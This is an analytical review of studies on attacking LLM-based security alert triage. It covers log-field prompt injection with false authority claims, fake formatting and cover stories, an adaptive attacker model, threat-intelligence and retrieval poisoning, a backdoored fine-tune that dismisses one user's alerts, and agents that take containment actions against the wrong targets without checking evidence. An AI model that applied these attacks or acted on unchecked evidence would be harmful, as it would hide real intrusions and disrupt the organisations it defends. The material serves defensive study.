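Pandey and Bhujang tested gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, on artificial logs. They asked it to label each log entry, summarise it or recommend a response. For each task they generated 200 entries, of which 120 recorded attacks such as password guessing and attempts to inject commands into a database. In each malicious entry, they added text to one field that an attacker could write to. They left the harmless entries unchanged.

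The added text was of four types: direct orders for the model to disregard its instructions, false claims that the text was a note from someone on the security team, formatting that made it look as if the log had ended and a verdict had already followed, and orders disguised as encoded data.

In the labelling task, the attacker succeeded if the model called a malicious entry benign. For recommendations, the attacker succeeded if the model advised doing nothing or discouraged escalation. For summaries, the attacker succeeded if the model left out the attack, accepted the added instruction or concluded that the entry was benign. Each cell below gives the attacker's success rate without defences, then the rate under the defence that worked best on average.

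| Type of text | Label | Summary | Recommended response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct order | 0% → 0% | 7% → 0% | 9% → 1% |
| False claim of authority | 68% → 33% | 49% → 24% | 34% → 20% |
| Imitated formatting | 17% → 16% | 96% → 38% | 39% → 10% |
| Order made to look encoded | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |

With 120 malicious entries per cell, the margin of error on the main figures is about 7 to 9 percentage points. All 48 combinations of text, defence and task added text to the malicious entries, so there is no direct measure of how often gpt-4o-mini would have missed these attacks without it. The rate was probably close to zero on labelling, because the model caught every attack that came with an order, though the orders themselves may have made it more suspicious.

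No direct command worked on gpt-4o-mini in the labelling task, but a false note from a colleague worked on two entries out of three. A SOC that tested its triage model only with direct commands would have missed this weakness.

Summaries were the weakest task. In one example, the log contained an obvious attempt to attack a database, and the model called it routine application traffic. Misleading summaries rarely used the word "benign". When the attacker's text imitated formatting, none of the undefended summaries explicitly labeled the activity benign, but 96% left out the attack, played it down or concluded that no action was necessary. Software that searched for benign verdicts would have missed nearly all of these misleading summaries. An analyst who reads only the summary can be misled even in a SOC where the model cannot close alerts.

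### What the defences achieved

Pandey and Bhujang compared three defences with an undefended prompt that included the log fields directly. The first defence, structured prompting, wrapped each field in a tag and told the model that its contents were untrusted data. The second added a keyword filter to structured prompting, and the third combined structured prompting with answers limited to fixed labels or pre-written sentences. Averaged across all tasks and types of text, attacks succeeded 26.6% of the time without defences, 17.3% with structured prompting, 13.2% with the added filter and 11.8% with limited answers.

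These averages understate the remaining risk because two of the four types of text almost never worked. An attacker would presumably choose one of the other two, false authority or imitated formatting, and the average across those two fell from about 51% to about 24%.

The defence that worked best on average did not work best against every attack. Structured prompting cut the success rate of false-authority attacks on the labelling task from 68% to 15%. When fixed answers were added, the rate rose to 33%, an increase probably too large to be explained by sampling error alone. The study didn't test the filter and the fixed answers together, so it doesn't show how well all these measures together would work.

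### Why fixed labels can still be wrong

Restricting the answer to a short list of labels prevents some problems. The model can't write a misleading paragraph, invent a new severity level or pass on a command that the attacker slipped into the log, and the action parser can reject anything that isn't on the list.

Restricting the model to a fixed list of labels doesn't prevent a wrong dismissal, because "benign" is on the list. The model reads the whole log before choosing a label, so the attacker's text has already affected its judgement. The restriction checks only whether the answer has a valid form. In the accountant's case, the record that closed the alert had a permitted value in every field, and it would have looked the same if a false note had led the model to write it.

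A restriction can even make the wrong label more likely. Suppose a model gives "suspicious" a probability of 50%, "benign" 30% and "malicious" 20%. If it picks the most likely answer, the alert stays open. If the format allows only "benign" and "malicious", the same model picks "benign", with a probability of 60% after rescaling:

0.30 / (0.30 + 0.20) = 0.60

The attacker's text only has to make "benign" a little more likely than "malicious", not convince the model that the activity is harmless. Pandey and Bhujang similarly suggest that the rise from 15% to 33% happened because a forced choice between two labels tipped more decisions towards "benign". They didn't test this explanation, and it may not fit their experiment, because their description of the method lists "suspicious" as a third label. Even so, a triage format with a "needs review" option is safer than one without it, provided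 that the software sends those alerts to a person.

### A simulated analyst got the answer wrong

Pandey and Bhujang also wrote a small program to stand in for the model. It returned verdicts without reading the logs, using success rates based on earlier research on prompt injection, so it takes little compute and gives the same result every time. They then compared its predictions with what gpt-4o-mini did.

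The program predicted that direct orders would succeed 92% of the time on the undefended labelling task, but the real success rate was 0%. Earlier studies had found such orders very effective, but they no longer worked on gpt-4o-mini. The program was more accurate for imitated formatting on undefended summaries, predicting 95% against a real figure of 96%, but it underestimated how much of that effect would remain with defences in place.

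The simulator, which was based on published research, had an average error of 30 percentage points on labelling, 27 on summaries and 22 on recommendations. Guessing 0% every time would have been more accurate, with average errors of about 13, 26 and 13 points. Pandey and Bhujang conclude that such simulators can help generate hypotheses but can't provide evidence that a model is robust.

When a study simulates the model, its results depend on assumptions about how a model behaves. Canale's study avoids this problem because it sent alerts from a simulated company to real models. Its logs are still artificial, as are those of Pandey and Bhujang. Real logs contain cut-off fields and vendor-specific formats that might make an injection easier or harder.

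If findings from older models predicted gpt-4o-mini's behavior badly, the gpt-4o-mini results may also be a poor guide to the models of late 2026. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) found very large differences even between models tested at the same point in time. Its agents read cloud logs containing planted commands and could run repair commands. They ran the planted command word for word in 0% of trials with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 86.2% with Llama 3.3 70B.

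### An attacker who can try again

Canale tested injection against newer models in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*. He began with fixed texts that resembled instructions, placed in fields such as command lines and engineers' written reasons for using emergency privileges. He ran each simulated period with and without the added text to see which verdicts the text changed.

The fixed texts had almost no effect. When they were scattered through half of the writable fields, the texts reached Gemini 3.1 flash-lite in 13 cases and Gemini 4 in 7, and neither model closed a case because of them. When they filled every writable field in the attacks' own events, flash-lite closed one case because of them but kept open three that it would otherwise have closed. Gemini 4 closed none and became more likely to call the affected cases malicious. About 10% of verdicts flipped anyway,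 so the one closed case could easily be chance.

This fits the results for direct orders on gpt-4o-mini. Canale's list consisted mainly of orders and imitations of technical formatting, and did not include the false claims of authority that had worked best on labels.

He then used a second copy of flash-lite as an attacker that could learn from failed attempts. It proposed text for fields that a real attacker could write, received only the resulting verdict, and tried again if the case stayed open. It had up to eight attempts against flash-lite and four against Gemini 4, where the budget also limited the number of cases.

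| | Flash-lite | Gemini 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack cases tested | 46 | 28 |
| Closed without any added text | 19 | 4 |
| Remaining cases attacked | 27 | 24 |
| Closed after one attempt | 22% | 17% |
| Closed within four attempts | 37% | 17% |
| Closed within eight attempts | 56% | not tested |

The 56% is 15 of 27 cases (95% confidence interval 37% to 72%), and the 17% is 4 of 24 (7% to 36%). At four attempts each, Gemini 4 looks more resistant, but the samples are too small to say by how much. A more capable attacker might have done better against both models.

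In total, flash-lite closed 34 of the 46 attacks, and it closed more than half of those 34 without any injected text. Protecting a weak triage model against injection would therefore leave a large share of its wrong dismissals in place.

A stricter rule for closing alerts reduced the attacker's success. When software allowed an alert to be closed only if the stated confidence was at least 0.9 and the alert was below a set risk level, the attacker got flash-lite to close 30% of the cases and Gemini 4 to close 8%.

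Canale also tested the attacker against his recommended pipeline, where fixed software restricts what the model may close. The attacker tried to hide seven attacks, with four rounds of feedback on each, and none disappeared from the queue. Gemini 4 closed the targeted alert twice, but each time the same attack had raised another alert that the attacker couldn't influence. This result is encouraging, but with only seven attacks tested, the attacker's true success rate could be as high as about 35%.

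### How realistic the feedback is

An outside attacker normally can't see the triage model's verdict. They might infer it from whether the SOC blocks them, but that evidence would be slow to arrive and ambiguous. The first-attempt rates of 22% and 17% may therefore be closer to what an attacker without feedback could achieve.

Failed attempts also risk exposing the attacker. Flash-lite classified the case as malicious in 85% of attempts, and Gemini 4 did so in 81%. An attacker who experiments on a live system would leave strange explanations attached to suspicious activity, and Canale suggests that a SOC could treat these explanations as a warning sign in themselves.

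Some text developed against one model also works on another, so an attacker could practise elsewhere. Canale took 227 texts that the attacker had produced against the two Gemini models and replayed them, without adapting them, to the small open model he had trained for triage. The version with both supervised and reinforcement training closed 5 of 34 attack cases without any added text, and 11 when the attacker could pick the best of the replayed texts for each case. Picking the best text requires feedback, so an attacker with only one try would do less well.

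### Why "treat every field as data" is not enough

Canale's prompt told the model to treat every field as untrusted data and never as an instruction. This probably helps against instructions planted in the logs, but the texts that succeeded in the retry test contained none. They were cover stories, such as a claim that someone had approved the activity or that it was routine maintenance.

A model can treat an attacker's cover story only as data and still be misled by it. Honest engineers write similar explanations in the same log fields, and SOC analysts want the model to consider them. If the model ignored all such explanations, it would send many harmless alerts back to the analysts.

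The log alone can't show whether an explanation written in it is true. If a command line mentions an approved repair, a ticket system or an on-call schedule can help confirm that someone approved it, as long as the attacker can't write to that source. The check also has to cover the details of the job, because a real ticket number may belong to an unrelated one.

Pandey and Bhujang recommend that software track the source of each piece of text, and that the model cite the fields behind any benign verdict. A reviewer could then see when the only support for closing an alert was a sentence the suspect had supplied. This would not catch every mistake, because a model can cite the right events and still misjudge them, as Canale's models did.

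False authority probably combines both problems, because a note that claims to come from the security team and asks for a benign label contains an order and a false statement about who wrote it. Structured prompting may have reduced the order's effect on gpt-4o-mini's label while leaving some of the effect of the claimed authorship, which would explain why the attack's success rate fell sharply but not to zero.

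### Text spread across several log entries

A larger study reports much higher success rates. In *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs* (USENIX Security, 2026), Karanjai, Lu and colleagues built a collection of 12,847 log entries, 2,569 of them containing hostile text, and tested three commercially used models. Without special defences, the attacks succeeded 83.4% of the time on average and 88.2% at most.

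The 83.4% figure covers four goals (hiding activity, creating false alarms, extracting information and taking control of the output), so it is not a rate of dismissed attacks. Some of these goals may be much easier than others. The figure is about three times the undefended average that Pandey and Bhujang measured, but they used a different model, different tasks and a set of texts in which half the types failed. The two studies don't contradict each other, and neither gives a success rate that a SOC could apply to its own system.

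Karanjai and colleagues also split a text across several log entries, which worked 76.4% of the time. Each fragment may look harmless by itself, so a filter that checks one entry at a time can miss it, but the model receives the entries together and can read the fragments as a single message. This is a particular concern in triage because SOCs deliberately give the model many events at once so that it can recognise an attack spread over several steps.

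Combining input filters, a hardened prompt and checks on the output reduced the attack success rate by 90.4%, to 8.4%. An attack that would otherwise have raised a clear alert would still have about a one-in-twelve chance of being dismissed, which is a considerable risk. However, most attempts would fail, and each failure would leave both the attack and the attempted deception visible to the SOC. Karanjai and colleagues conclude that people should continue to oversee security-critical decisions.

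### Attempts outside the laboratory

Criminals and state-backed groups have begun to write text aimed at AI security tools, but in the documented cases the text was inside malware, not logs. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (June 2025) describes the earliest known case, a malware prototype containing a prompt injection. According to Check Point Research's *AI Evasion*, the injection was meant to make AI tools classify the malware as benign, but it failed.

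SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) analyses a more elaborate example from a year later, a program that steals data from Apple computers and gives its operator remote control. The researchers link it with high confidence to a cluster of North Korean-aligned activity. The program contains 38 fake system messages about problems such as expired credentials and full disks. These messages imitate the format an analysis tool might use to pass material to its model, apparently to make the model stop early or refuse to continue.

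When a model returns no usable verdict, whether the attack stays hidden depends on what the action parser does with the alert. If the parser sends it to an analyst, as Elastic's workflow does with every alert it doesn't close, the attacker has only taken up some of the SOC's time. If the parser treats a missing verdict as harmless, the attacker gets the alert dismissed even though the model never classified it as harmless.

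SentinelLABS mentions two further cases. The security company Socket found that a malicious software package contained a false header meant to disrupt AI analysis, and leaked code from malware called Shai-Hulud contained a string intended to stop Anthropic's Claude Code from examining it. SentinelLABS based its analysis on reading the program's code and doesn't report that any tool or SOC was fooled.

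*The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (2026), which classifies prompt injections by their parts, lists getting malware judged benign as the aim observed in practice. It lists suppressing alerts and preventing escalations as proposed extensions.

A limited search of public reports found no case in which text in a log led a working SOC to dismiss an alert. This is only weak reassurance, because successful attempts are less likely to be reported than failed ones. An analyst who investigates an alert can find the strange text and publish it, but nobody has a reason to reopen an alert that has been dismissed.

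## Can planted threat intelligence or a tampered model hide an attack?

An attacker can also mislead a triage model without writing anything in the victim's logs, either by publishing false threat intelligence that the SOC's software then collects or by tampering with the model before the SOC installs it. Both methods have worked on real models in small experiments, but the experiments with false intelligence tested related tasks, such as analysing software vulnerabilities, rather than alert triage. The figures that look most relevant to a SOC come from a simulation that didn't use a language model.

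### How an outside document reaches the model

In the accountant's case, the model closed the alert because a retrieved passage described the address as an exit point of a commercial VPN service. Suppose the intruder wrote that passage in a blog post published a month before the attack. A threat intelligence feed picks up the post, and the SOC's software stores it alongside genuine reports. When the alert arrives, the post ranks near the top of the similarity search because it is about that address, so the software includes it in the model's input.

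The attacker has to guess what the SOC will search for and get the post into a source that the SOC collects. The second step may be harder. Elastic's triage model, for instance, draws on research that Elastic publishes, which an outsider can't easily add to. Planting a post is much easier when the SOC collects open blogs and social media posts.

Once an attacker has access to a collection, a few planted documents can degrade its search results. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) tested this on two public collections of scientific and medical texts. Five documents aimed at a particular query made up 0.10% to 0.14% of a collection. They lowered the ranking quality of a combined keyword and vector search from 0.465 to 0.183 in one collection and from 0.267 to 0.160 in the other, where 1 is a perfect ranking. The experiment measured only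 search results, so it doesn't show what a model would have answered.

### When several reports agree

People trust a claim more when several sources agree on it, which is reasonable if each source checked the claim separately. Suppose a typical report is wrong about an address 20% of the time. Five independent reports would all make the same mistake at most about 0.03% of the time (0.2 multiplied by itself five times). If four of them had copied the first, all five would be wrong 20% of the time. An attacker can make a lie look independently confirmed by publishing five versions of it, which takes little more effort than publishing one.

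Language models often fail to distinguish several distinct texts from paraphrases of a single text. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) gave four models documents of one kind or the other that contradicted their initial answers to yes-or-no questions. A Gemini 2.5 model changed its answer on 64% of questions when the documents were distinct and on 76% when they were paraphrases. The other three models also changed their answers more often for paraphrases, by 6 to 9 percentage points.

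In Llama 3.1 70B, however, distinct documents worked better than paraphrases when there were only one or two of them. Paraphrases also lost much of their advantage when the model had first seen one document on each side of the question. A SOC whose collection contains a truthful report on the same address is therefore in a better position than one that has only the attacker's version.

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested whether a reputable source can outweigh repetition. They gave 13 open-weight models conflicting facts about invented people and places, each attributed to a source. The models generally preferred a government agency's version to a social media user's. But when the social media user's version appeared twice, all 13 preferred it, even though the same user was the source both times. When the researchers showed that version once and named two users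 as its sources, the models still preferred the government's version. Repeated text seems to have influenced the models more than the number of sources did.

Telling models to assess credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore their original preference. Extra training of one small model, Gemma 3 4B, reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79%. Neither study used security questions, but a SOC could apply the finding with little effort by merging near-identical passages before the model reads them.

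Close agreement among documents can be a sign that they were planted. *GuardRAG* (2026) examined 900 cases in which planted documents had reached a model's input, and in 862 of them a clustering program put all the planted documents in one group. Those cases came from general question-answering collections, though. When a new hacking campaign comes to light, many legitimate articles restate the findings of the one company that discovered it, so a filter that treated tight clusters as suspicious could discard the only true warning.

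### A formula for a poisoned SOC

*Adversarial Hallucination Engineering* (2025), a preprint that has not been through peer review, applies the idea of false agreement to a SOC. It considers an attacker who plants up to five documents about the same vulnerability: one makes a false claim, three repeat it in other words, and one imitates a reputable source. The attacker has one of three goals:

- An induced false negative, in which the SOC treats a real attack as harmless. In the accountant's case, false posts about the VPN service would serve this goal.
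- A misdirected response, in which the SOC acts against the wrong target, such as a supplier's website.
- Confused intelligence, in which analysts come to believe something false about who is attacking or how. They might then search the network for traces of the wrong group.

The attack succeeds only after a chain of events. The model has to state a fabricated claim, the action parser has to turn that claim into a change, and the change has to be the one the attacker wanted. For the first two steps, the preprint gives these probabilities:

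P(fabrication) = base + αh + β · h(h − 1)/2

P(harmful action, given a fabrication) = 0.40 + γh

Here h is the number of planted documents among the ten that the software retrieves, and "base" is the chance that the model fabricates something when none are planted. The α term adds a fixed amount for each planted document. The β term adds a further amount for each of the h(h − 1)/2 pairs of planted documents, to represent the extra effect of their agreement. The γ term makes a fabrication more likely to lead to an action as h grows.

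The average rate of harmful actions across three model sizes rose from 3.23% with no planted documents to 38.18% with five. With five, the attacker achieved their goal in 22.71% of trials.

### What the 38% measures

Those percentages reflect only the formula, because no language model read any documents. For each trial, a program computed the probabilities above and drew random numbers to decide the outcome. The three "models" are labels for different settings, and the planted documents are placeholder text. The simulation also fixes h in advance, so it doesn't test whether the search would have found the documents.

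The preprint doesn't state the values of α, β and γ, but its results are enough to estimate them. With nothing planted, the chance of a harmful action is the base rate times 0.40, so the base rate must average about 8.1%. Setting α to 0.06, β to 0.02 and γ to 0.05 then comes close to every published average:

| Planted documents | Chance of fabrication | Chance it becomes a harmful action | Harmful actions, calculated | Harmful actions, published |
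|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.1% | 40% | 3.2% | 3.23% |
| 1 | 14.1% | 45% | 6.3% | 6.21% |
| 3 | 32.1% | 55% | 17.6% | 17.71% |
| 5 | 58.1% | 65% | 37.7% | 38.18% |

Other values might fit about as well, but the table shows how little the simulation adds to its assumptions. Each published average comes from 30,000 random draws, so it is a precise estimate of what the formula implies, but more draws would not provide any more information about a real SOC.

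*Adversarial Hallucination Engineering* presents the faster-than-linear growth in fabrications as a result, but it comes from the β term the author added. Without that term, the chance of fabrication in the table would rise linearly, reaching 38% at five documents instead of 58%. Harmful actions would still grow slightly faster than linearly because of γ, but would reach only about 25%.

The finding that larger models are easier to mislead also comes from the author's assumptions. In the published formula, only the base rate depends on the model, and the author gave larger models a higher one. Naphade found the opposite tendency in ten real models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The larger models' answers tended to change less when documents were added, although size explained only about half of the variation.

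The rates for the last step in the chain also look like settings someone entered, because they are so round. Dividing the attacker's successes by the harmful actions gives about 5% with no planted documents, 30% with one, and 60% with three or five.

### A check that was also simulated

The preprint proposes a defence called Chain-of-Thought Attestation, which would hold back doubtful claims for a person to review. It would identify them using the model's uncertainty about the words it wrote, how well the claim can be traced to the retrieved passages, and the reputation of the source.

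Uncertainty here means entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spread its probability over the possible next words:

H = −Σ p · log₂(p)

A model that gives two words 50% each has an entropy of 1 bit. One that gives them 99% and 1% has an entropy of 0.08 bits, so its choice is nearly certain.

The simulation blocks a fixed share of successful attacks at random, without calculating any of these signals. The check reduced the attacker's success rate from 10.58% to 4.76% with three planted documents, and from 22.71% to 10.22% with five. Both are reductions of 55.0%, although the preprint describes the blocked share as rising with the number of documents. The reported 8% delay is also a constant, and the 7% false alarm rate appears to be one.

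A working version might do worse against the attack it is meant to stop. Five documents that agree would probably make the model confident in the false claim, so entropy would be low. The claim would also be easy to trace, because it appears in the retrieved passages. The remaining signal is source reputation, and one of the planted documents imitates a reputable source. The preprint also describes the trigger in two incompatible ways. In one description, any of the three signals is enough. In the other, the check acts only when entropy is high and the link to the passages is weak, and a false claim supported by several planted documents would not meet that condition.

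Tracing a claim to its source is also difficult if the software relies on the model to identify that source. Naphade asked Llama 3.1 70B which document had influenced its answer the most, then removed the documents one at a time to check. The model identified the right document for only 26% of 200 questions.

The simulation is still useful as a plan for an experiment. It splits the risk into three quantities whose product is the attacker's success rate. With five planted documents, these are roughly 58%, 65% and 60%, which multiply to about 23%. A SOC could measure each quantity by putting harmless false notes into a test copy of its own collection. Because the quantities multiply, a SOC doesn't have to make the model immune. If the parser never closes an alert based on an outside document, the second quantity falls to zero for dismissals, however easily the model is misled.

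### Planted reports and real models

*Poisoned Playbooks* (Park, Choi and Nam, 2026) reports the kind of test that the simulation leaves out, though its AI agents had a different job. They had to work out how to exploit software vulnerabilities, with help from a collection of 8,651 security write-ups. For each task, the researchers added one false write-up, which took 30 to 60 minutes to write, and checked whether the agent's strategy came to depend on the false claim.

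The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, faced false claims about 11 real vulnerabilities, and whether it accepted each one depended on what it could check. It rejected the claims about all three well-known vulnerabilities, including Log4Shell, from 2021. The other eight vulnerabilities became public after the model's training data ended. The agent accepted the claims about seven of them, all of which concerned how software behaves while running, something it couldn't see from the vulnerability description. It rejected the eighth claim, about the database Redis, using specific knowledge of that program, although an earlier model had accepted it.

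Seven out of seven is striking, but the sample is small and the 95% confidence interval runs from 59% to 100%. Park and colleagues propose that agents reject claims they can check in the code, sometimes reject claims they can judge from memory, and always accept claims about behaviour they can't observe. This is plausible, but the researchers sorted the real vulnerabilities into these categories partly based on which claims the agent accepted, so the "always" is partly a result of the sorting.

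GPT-5.3 and Gemini 3.0 Pro accepted the false claim in all nine practice challenges, with effects that resembled the goals in the simulation. The agent dismissed a genuine vulnerability in four challenges, went after the wrong target in three, and pursued the right vulnerability with a faulty method in two. These tests favoured the attacker because they gave the agent no correct write-up to compare with the false claim. That is quite realistic for a vulnerability that became public yesterday, but not for Log4Shell.

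A triage model faces similar claims. A login record doesn't show who operates the IP address the login came from, so a post that attributes the address to a VPN service is hard to refute from the alert alone. Direct testing is needed to determine whether triage models accept such posts as readily as these agents did.

In five challenges, Park and colleagues told the agent to separate claims it could verify from those it couldn't, and its acceptance of the false claims fell from 100% to roughly zero. The agent also had source code to consult in these cases, and without it the instruction would not have led to the right answer. Retrieving several sources also helped, but only if at least one of them was correct.

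### A tampered library of attack descriptions

*RAG-targeted Adversarial Attack on LLM-based Threat Detection and Mitigation Framework* (Ikbarieh, Aryal and Gupta, 2025) reports a milder effect on a system closer to a SOC. The system protects internet-connected devices such as cameras and industrial sensors. A conventional classifier identifies the type of attack in the network traffic. The software then retrieves a short description of that type from its library, and ChatGPT-5 Thinking explains the attack and recommends countermeasures.

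The researchers swapped words in the library's descriptions for near-synonyms until a small language model they had trained for the purpose misclassified one type of attack as another. In one case, changing five words made the model classify a description of port scanning as vulnerability scanning. They then replaced the original descriptions in the library with the altered ones.

The advice got slightly worse. On one set of recorded traffic, the researchers' mean rating of it fell from 9.73 to 8.69 out of 10, and the mean rating by eight language models fell from 9.85 to 9.23. On another set, the researchers' mean fell from 9.67 to 8.43 and the models' from 9.69 to 8.62. After the port-scanning change, for example, ChatGPT-5 Thinking no longer recommended a tool made specifically to detect port scans.

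The drop may partly reflect the scoring method. The researchers rated the results of their own attack, and the published prompt for the model judges puts the pre-attack answer first. Even if the scores are accurate, the experiment doesn't show an attack being hidden, because the classifier had already detected it and the prompt to ChatGPT-5 Thinking still included its correct name. The attacker would also need write access to the library, which is much harder to get than a blog to post on. The design suggests a useful safeguard, which is to have a separate program decide whether there is an alert, so that a retrieved document can't erase it.

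### Scoring the source instead of the text

A well-written lie about a new attack looks just like a truthful report, so some researchers judge documents by where they come from. Jia, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *AuthRank*, adapted PageRank, the method Google used to rank web pages by the links pointing to them. Threat reports rarely cite one another, so a language model reads pairs of similar documents and estimates how far the later one builds on the earlier one. If it does, the software records a citation. Each document d then gets a score:

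S(d) = 0.15/n + 0.85 × Σ [share of c's citations that go to d] × S(c)

where n is the number of documents and the sum covers every document c that cites d. A citation from a high-scoring document is worth more than one from an obscure blog. The software lowers the scores of old documents, adds credit for authors whose earlier work scored well, and rescales the result to between 0 and 1. When a query arrives, it retrieves twice as many passages as it needs by similarity and keeps the half with the highest scores. The model also sees the scores and has instructions to use them.

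This improved accuracy by about 10% to 15% in most cases on a public set of general questions with one to five planted documents each. The tests on threat intelligence were much smaller. Jia and colleagues asked five questions about known hacking groups, with ten planted passages for each, in a collection of about 300 excerpts. The system answered four correctly and declined to answer the fifth, for which it had retrieved only planted passages.

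Their most relevant example closely matches the accountant's case. An attacker prepares a domain for a future campaign and publishes a blog post describing it as harmless. Without source scores, the model classified the domain as benign from that post alone, but when the scores were included, its output was that it lacked reliable information. An action parser that sends "unknown" verdicts to an analyst would keep the alert open.

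This scoring puts honest newcomers at a disadvantage. Only later documents can cite a report, so every report starts with no citations and the minimum score of 0.15/n, whether it is true or false. Credit for past work helps established authors but not a researcher who has never published. If that researcher is the first to warn that an address belongs to attackers, the system may exclude the warning from the model's input. The model could then produce a false negative, the kind of error the defence is meant to prevent. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that new truthful reports score low, but they did not measure how often the system suppresses them.

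One way to reduce this drawback would be to let a report from an unknown source keep an alert open but not close one. An attacker could then waste analysts' time with false warnings, but could not use an unknown blog to get an alert closed. None of these studies tested such a rule.

The tests also don't include an attacker who knows about the scores. Such an attacker could publish supporting documents over several months or imitate a respected author.

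### Checks at every stage

Ceraku's *RAG-H* combines source scores with checks before and after retrieval. It gives each new document a trust score based on its digital signature, format and source's reputation. It rejects documents with low scores and labels those with middling ones. Retrieval uses a two-step ranking like AuthRank's, and a filter then deletes lines that look like instructions to the model. If the evidence is weak or contradictory, the system passes the case to an analyst.

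Ceraku tested this with GPT-4o-mini on 300 documents, 90 of them planted, and 100 automatically generated questions. The system retrieved five documents per question. With ordinary retrieval, the median share of planted documents was about three in five. The defences reduced it to about two in five. Two planted documents could still do harm, because in the experiment by Schuster and colleagues, two copies of a false claim were enough to outweigh one government source.

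Accuracy fell when the defences were on, even with no planted documents in the collection, and fell further with planted documents present. Ceraku attributes this to refusals, which the test counted as wrong answers, and argues that a refusal is safer than a confident mistake. That is reasonable for closing alerts, but each refusal also leaves work for someone. The study's main measure was meant to be a "Poison Impact Rate", but the study reports no value for it, so it isn't clear how many harmful answers the refusals prevented.

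An unknown but truthful source could do worse under this system than under AuthRank, because the software may reject its report before storing it. The system raises a source's reputation when analysts confirm its reports, but they can't confirm a report that was never stored. The experiment used simulated analyst feedback.

### A model trained to ignore one user

All of these defences depend on the model itself being sound. *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (Karlsen and Eilertsen, 2025) describes a hypothetical security team at a critical infrastructure operator that runs an open model on its own machines. The team finds and adopts a fine-tuned version (one trained further for a particular task) because it scores better on a security benchmark. Whoever trained it also taught it to dismiss every alert about a user called Alice.

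To test the idea, they generated 1,000 simple alerts about suspicious processes, 850 of them benign and 150 malicious. They added 100 malicious alerts about Alice, falsely labeled "benign", and trained two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B, on the combined set. They tested the models on another 100 malicious alerts about Alice. For comparison, they also trained both models without the false labels.

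| Model | Training | Accuracy on the general test | Alice's malicious alerts called benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 18.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Clean | 96% | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Poisoned | 82.7% | 100% |
| Qwen3 4B | None | 17.3% | 0% |
| Qwen3 4B | Clean | 86% | 71% |
| Qwen3 4B | Poisoned | 82.7% | 100% |

Both poisoned models dismissed all of Alice's malicious alerts. But the cleanly trained models already dismissed many of them, so the false labels raised the dismissal rate by 80 percentage points in Llama and only 29 in Qwen.

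The poisoned models also may not have singled out Alice at all. Since 85% of the original alerts were benign, a model that always answered "benign" would score about 85%. Both poisoned models scored 82.7% and untrained Qwen scored 17.3%. These scores add up to exactly 100%, as they would if the poisoned models called every alert benign and untrained Qwen called every alert malicious. Karlsen and Eilertsen don't report how the poisoned models handled malicious alerts about other users. If the models dismissed those too, the training made them useless for triage rather than giving them a hidden blind spot.

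It is still reasonable to worry that a tampered model could have a hidden blind spot. Karlsen and Eilertsen cite earlier research in which an attack needed nearly the same number of poisoned examples even as models and datasets grew. They also cite work in which hidden behaviour survived standard safety training.

Counting errors on malicious and benign alerts separately would expose a model that calls everything benign. To look for a hidden trigger, a SOC can change only the username in a malicious alert and see whether the verdict changes. This test covers only the names and fields the SOC tries. The attacker could have chosen any string as the trigger, including one that doesn't appear in the company's records until the day of the attack.

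## How does a model's output lead to action against the wrong target?

A model that recognises a real attack can still cause a misdirected response by picking the wrong target. In the accountant's case, the right response would be to lock her account or block the intruder's address. A model can miss those targets in three ways.

A model can act before it has identified the right target. For example, if the log shows five accounts that signed in around 02:14, the model might reset all five without first looking up which one the intruder used. It can also mistake a harmless entity for a hostile one, such as when it isolates the company's mail server because the server's name appears next to the intruder's address. Or it can follow planted evidence to a target the attacker chose, leading the SOC to shut down its own payment system. These causes can combine, because a model that checks very little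 is also easier to confuse or deceive.

A model can mistake routine activity for an attack. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026), a SOC manager said that a model kept flagging the company's nightly backups because large encrypted transfers at night look like data theft. If software had acted on the model's output, it would have cut off the backup server.

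A model's output can describe an incident correctly and still name the wrong target. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI agents working together on behalf of different people or organisations, describes records in which the text named the compromised host but the containment field named a decoy. In the accountant's record, this would mean a correct `reason` and a wrong `target`, and the parser acts on `target`. The study's security scenarios gave one agent private instructions to cover up the truth, so the example doesn't show how often a triage model without such instructions would make this mistake.

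### Four models with permission to act

The most direct measurement comes from *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026), which simulates security incidents and lets a model respond to them. Each attack follows the same general path, from a phishing email to stolen login details, a move to other machines, and finally an attempt to copy data out of the company. A second language model plays the attacker within fixed rules, and the attack advances while the defender is still investigating.

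The defending model has up to 15 steps. It can search the logs, open an email or read an alert. It can also isolate a machine, block a domain or reset a user's account. It finishes by submitting a report. A program compares the containment actions with the known facts of the incident and ignores the report's description of them.

Barnes ran 40 episodes with each of four models from late 2025. An episode is one attempt at one incident.

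| Model | Episodes with any containment | Episodes with a wrong containment action | Containment actions that followed a check of trusted evidence | Average step of first containment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 40 (100%) | 33 (82.5%) | 37.5% | 4.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25 (62.5%) | 18 (45%) | 39.2% | 10.6 |
| Gemini 3 | 30 (75%) | 23 (57.5%) | 42.9% | 8.6 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 37 (92.5%) | 26 (65%) | 54.2% | 9.0 |

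The fourth column is the best evidence that models act too early. Each log, alert and email in the simulation has a trust level, and an action counts as checked only if the model first fetched trusted evidence about that target. Three of the four models took most of their containment actions without this check. DeepSeek 3.2 checked slightly more than half of its own.

A model that waited longer before acting did not necessarily check its target first. Claude Sonnet 4.5 used about 70% of the episode before its first containment action, but it had checked the target barely more often than GPT-5.2, which acted at step 4. It may have spent the extra steps reading about other parts of the incident.

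According to Barnes, every model that acted had correctly identified the real threat, so the models lacked restraint rather than the ability to detect an attack. A model that blocks the attacker's domain and then two others to be safe would fit this explanation. But the results don't separate the wrong actions by cause, so some may come from confusing one entity with another.

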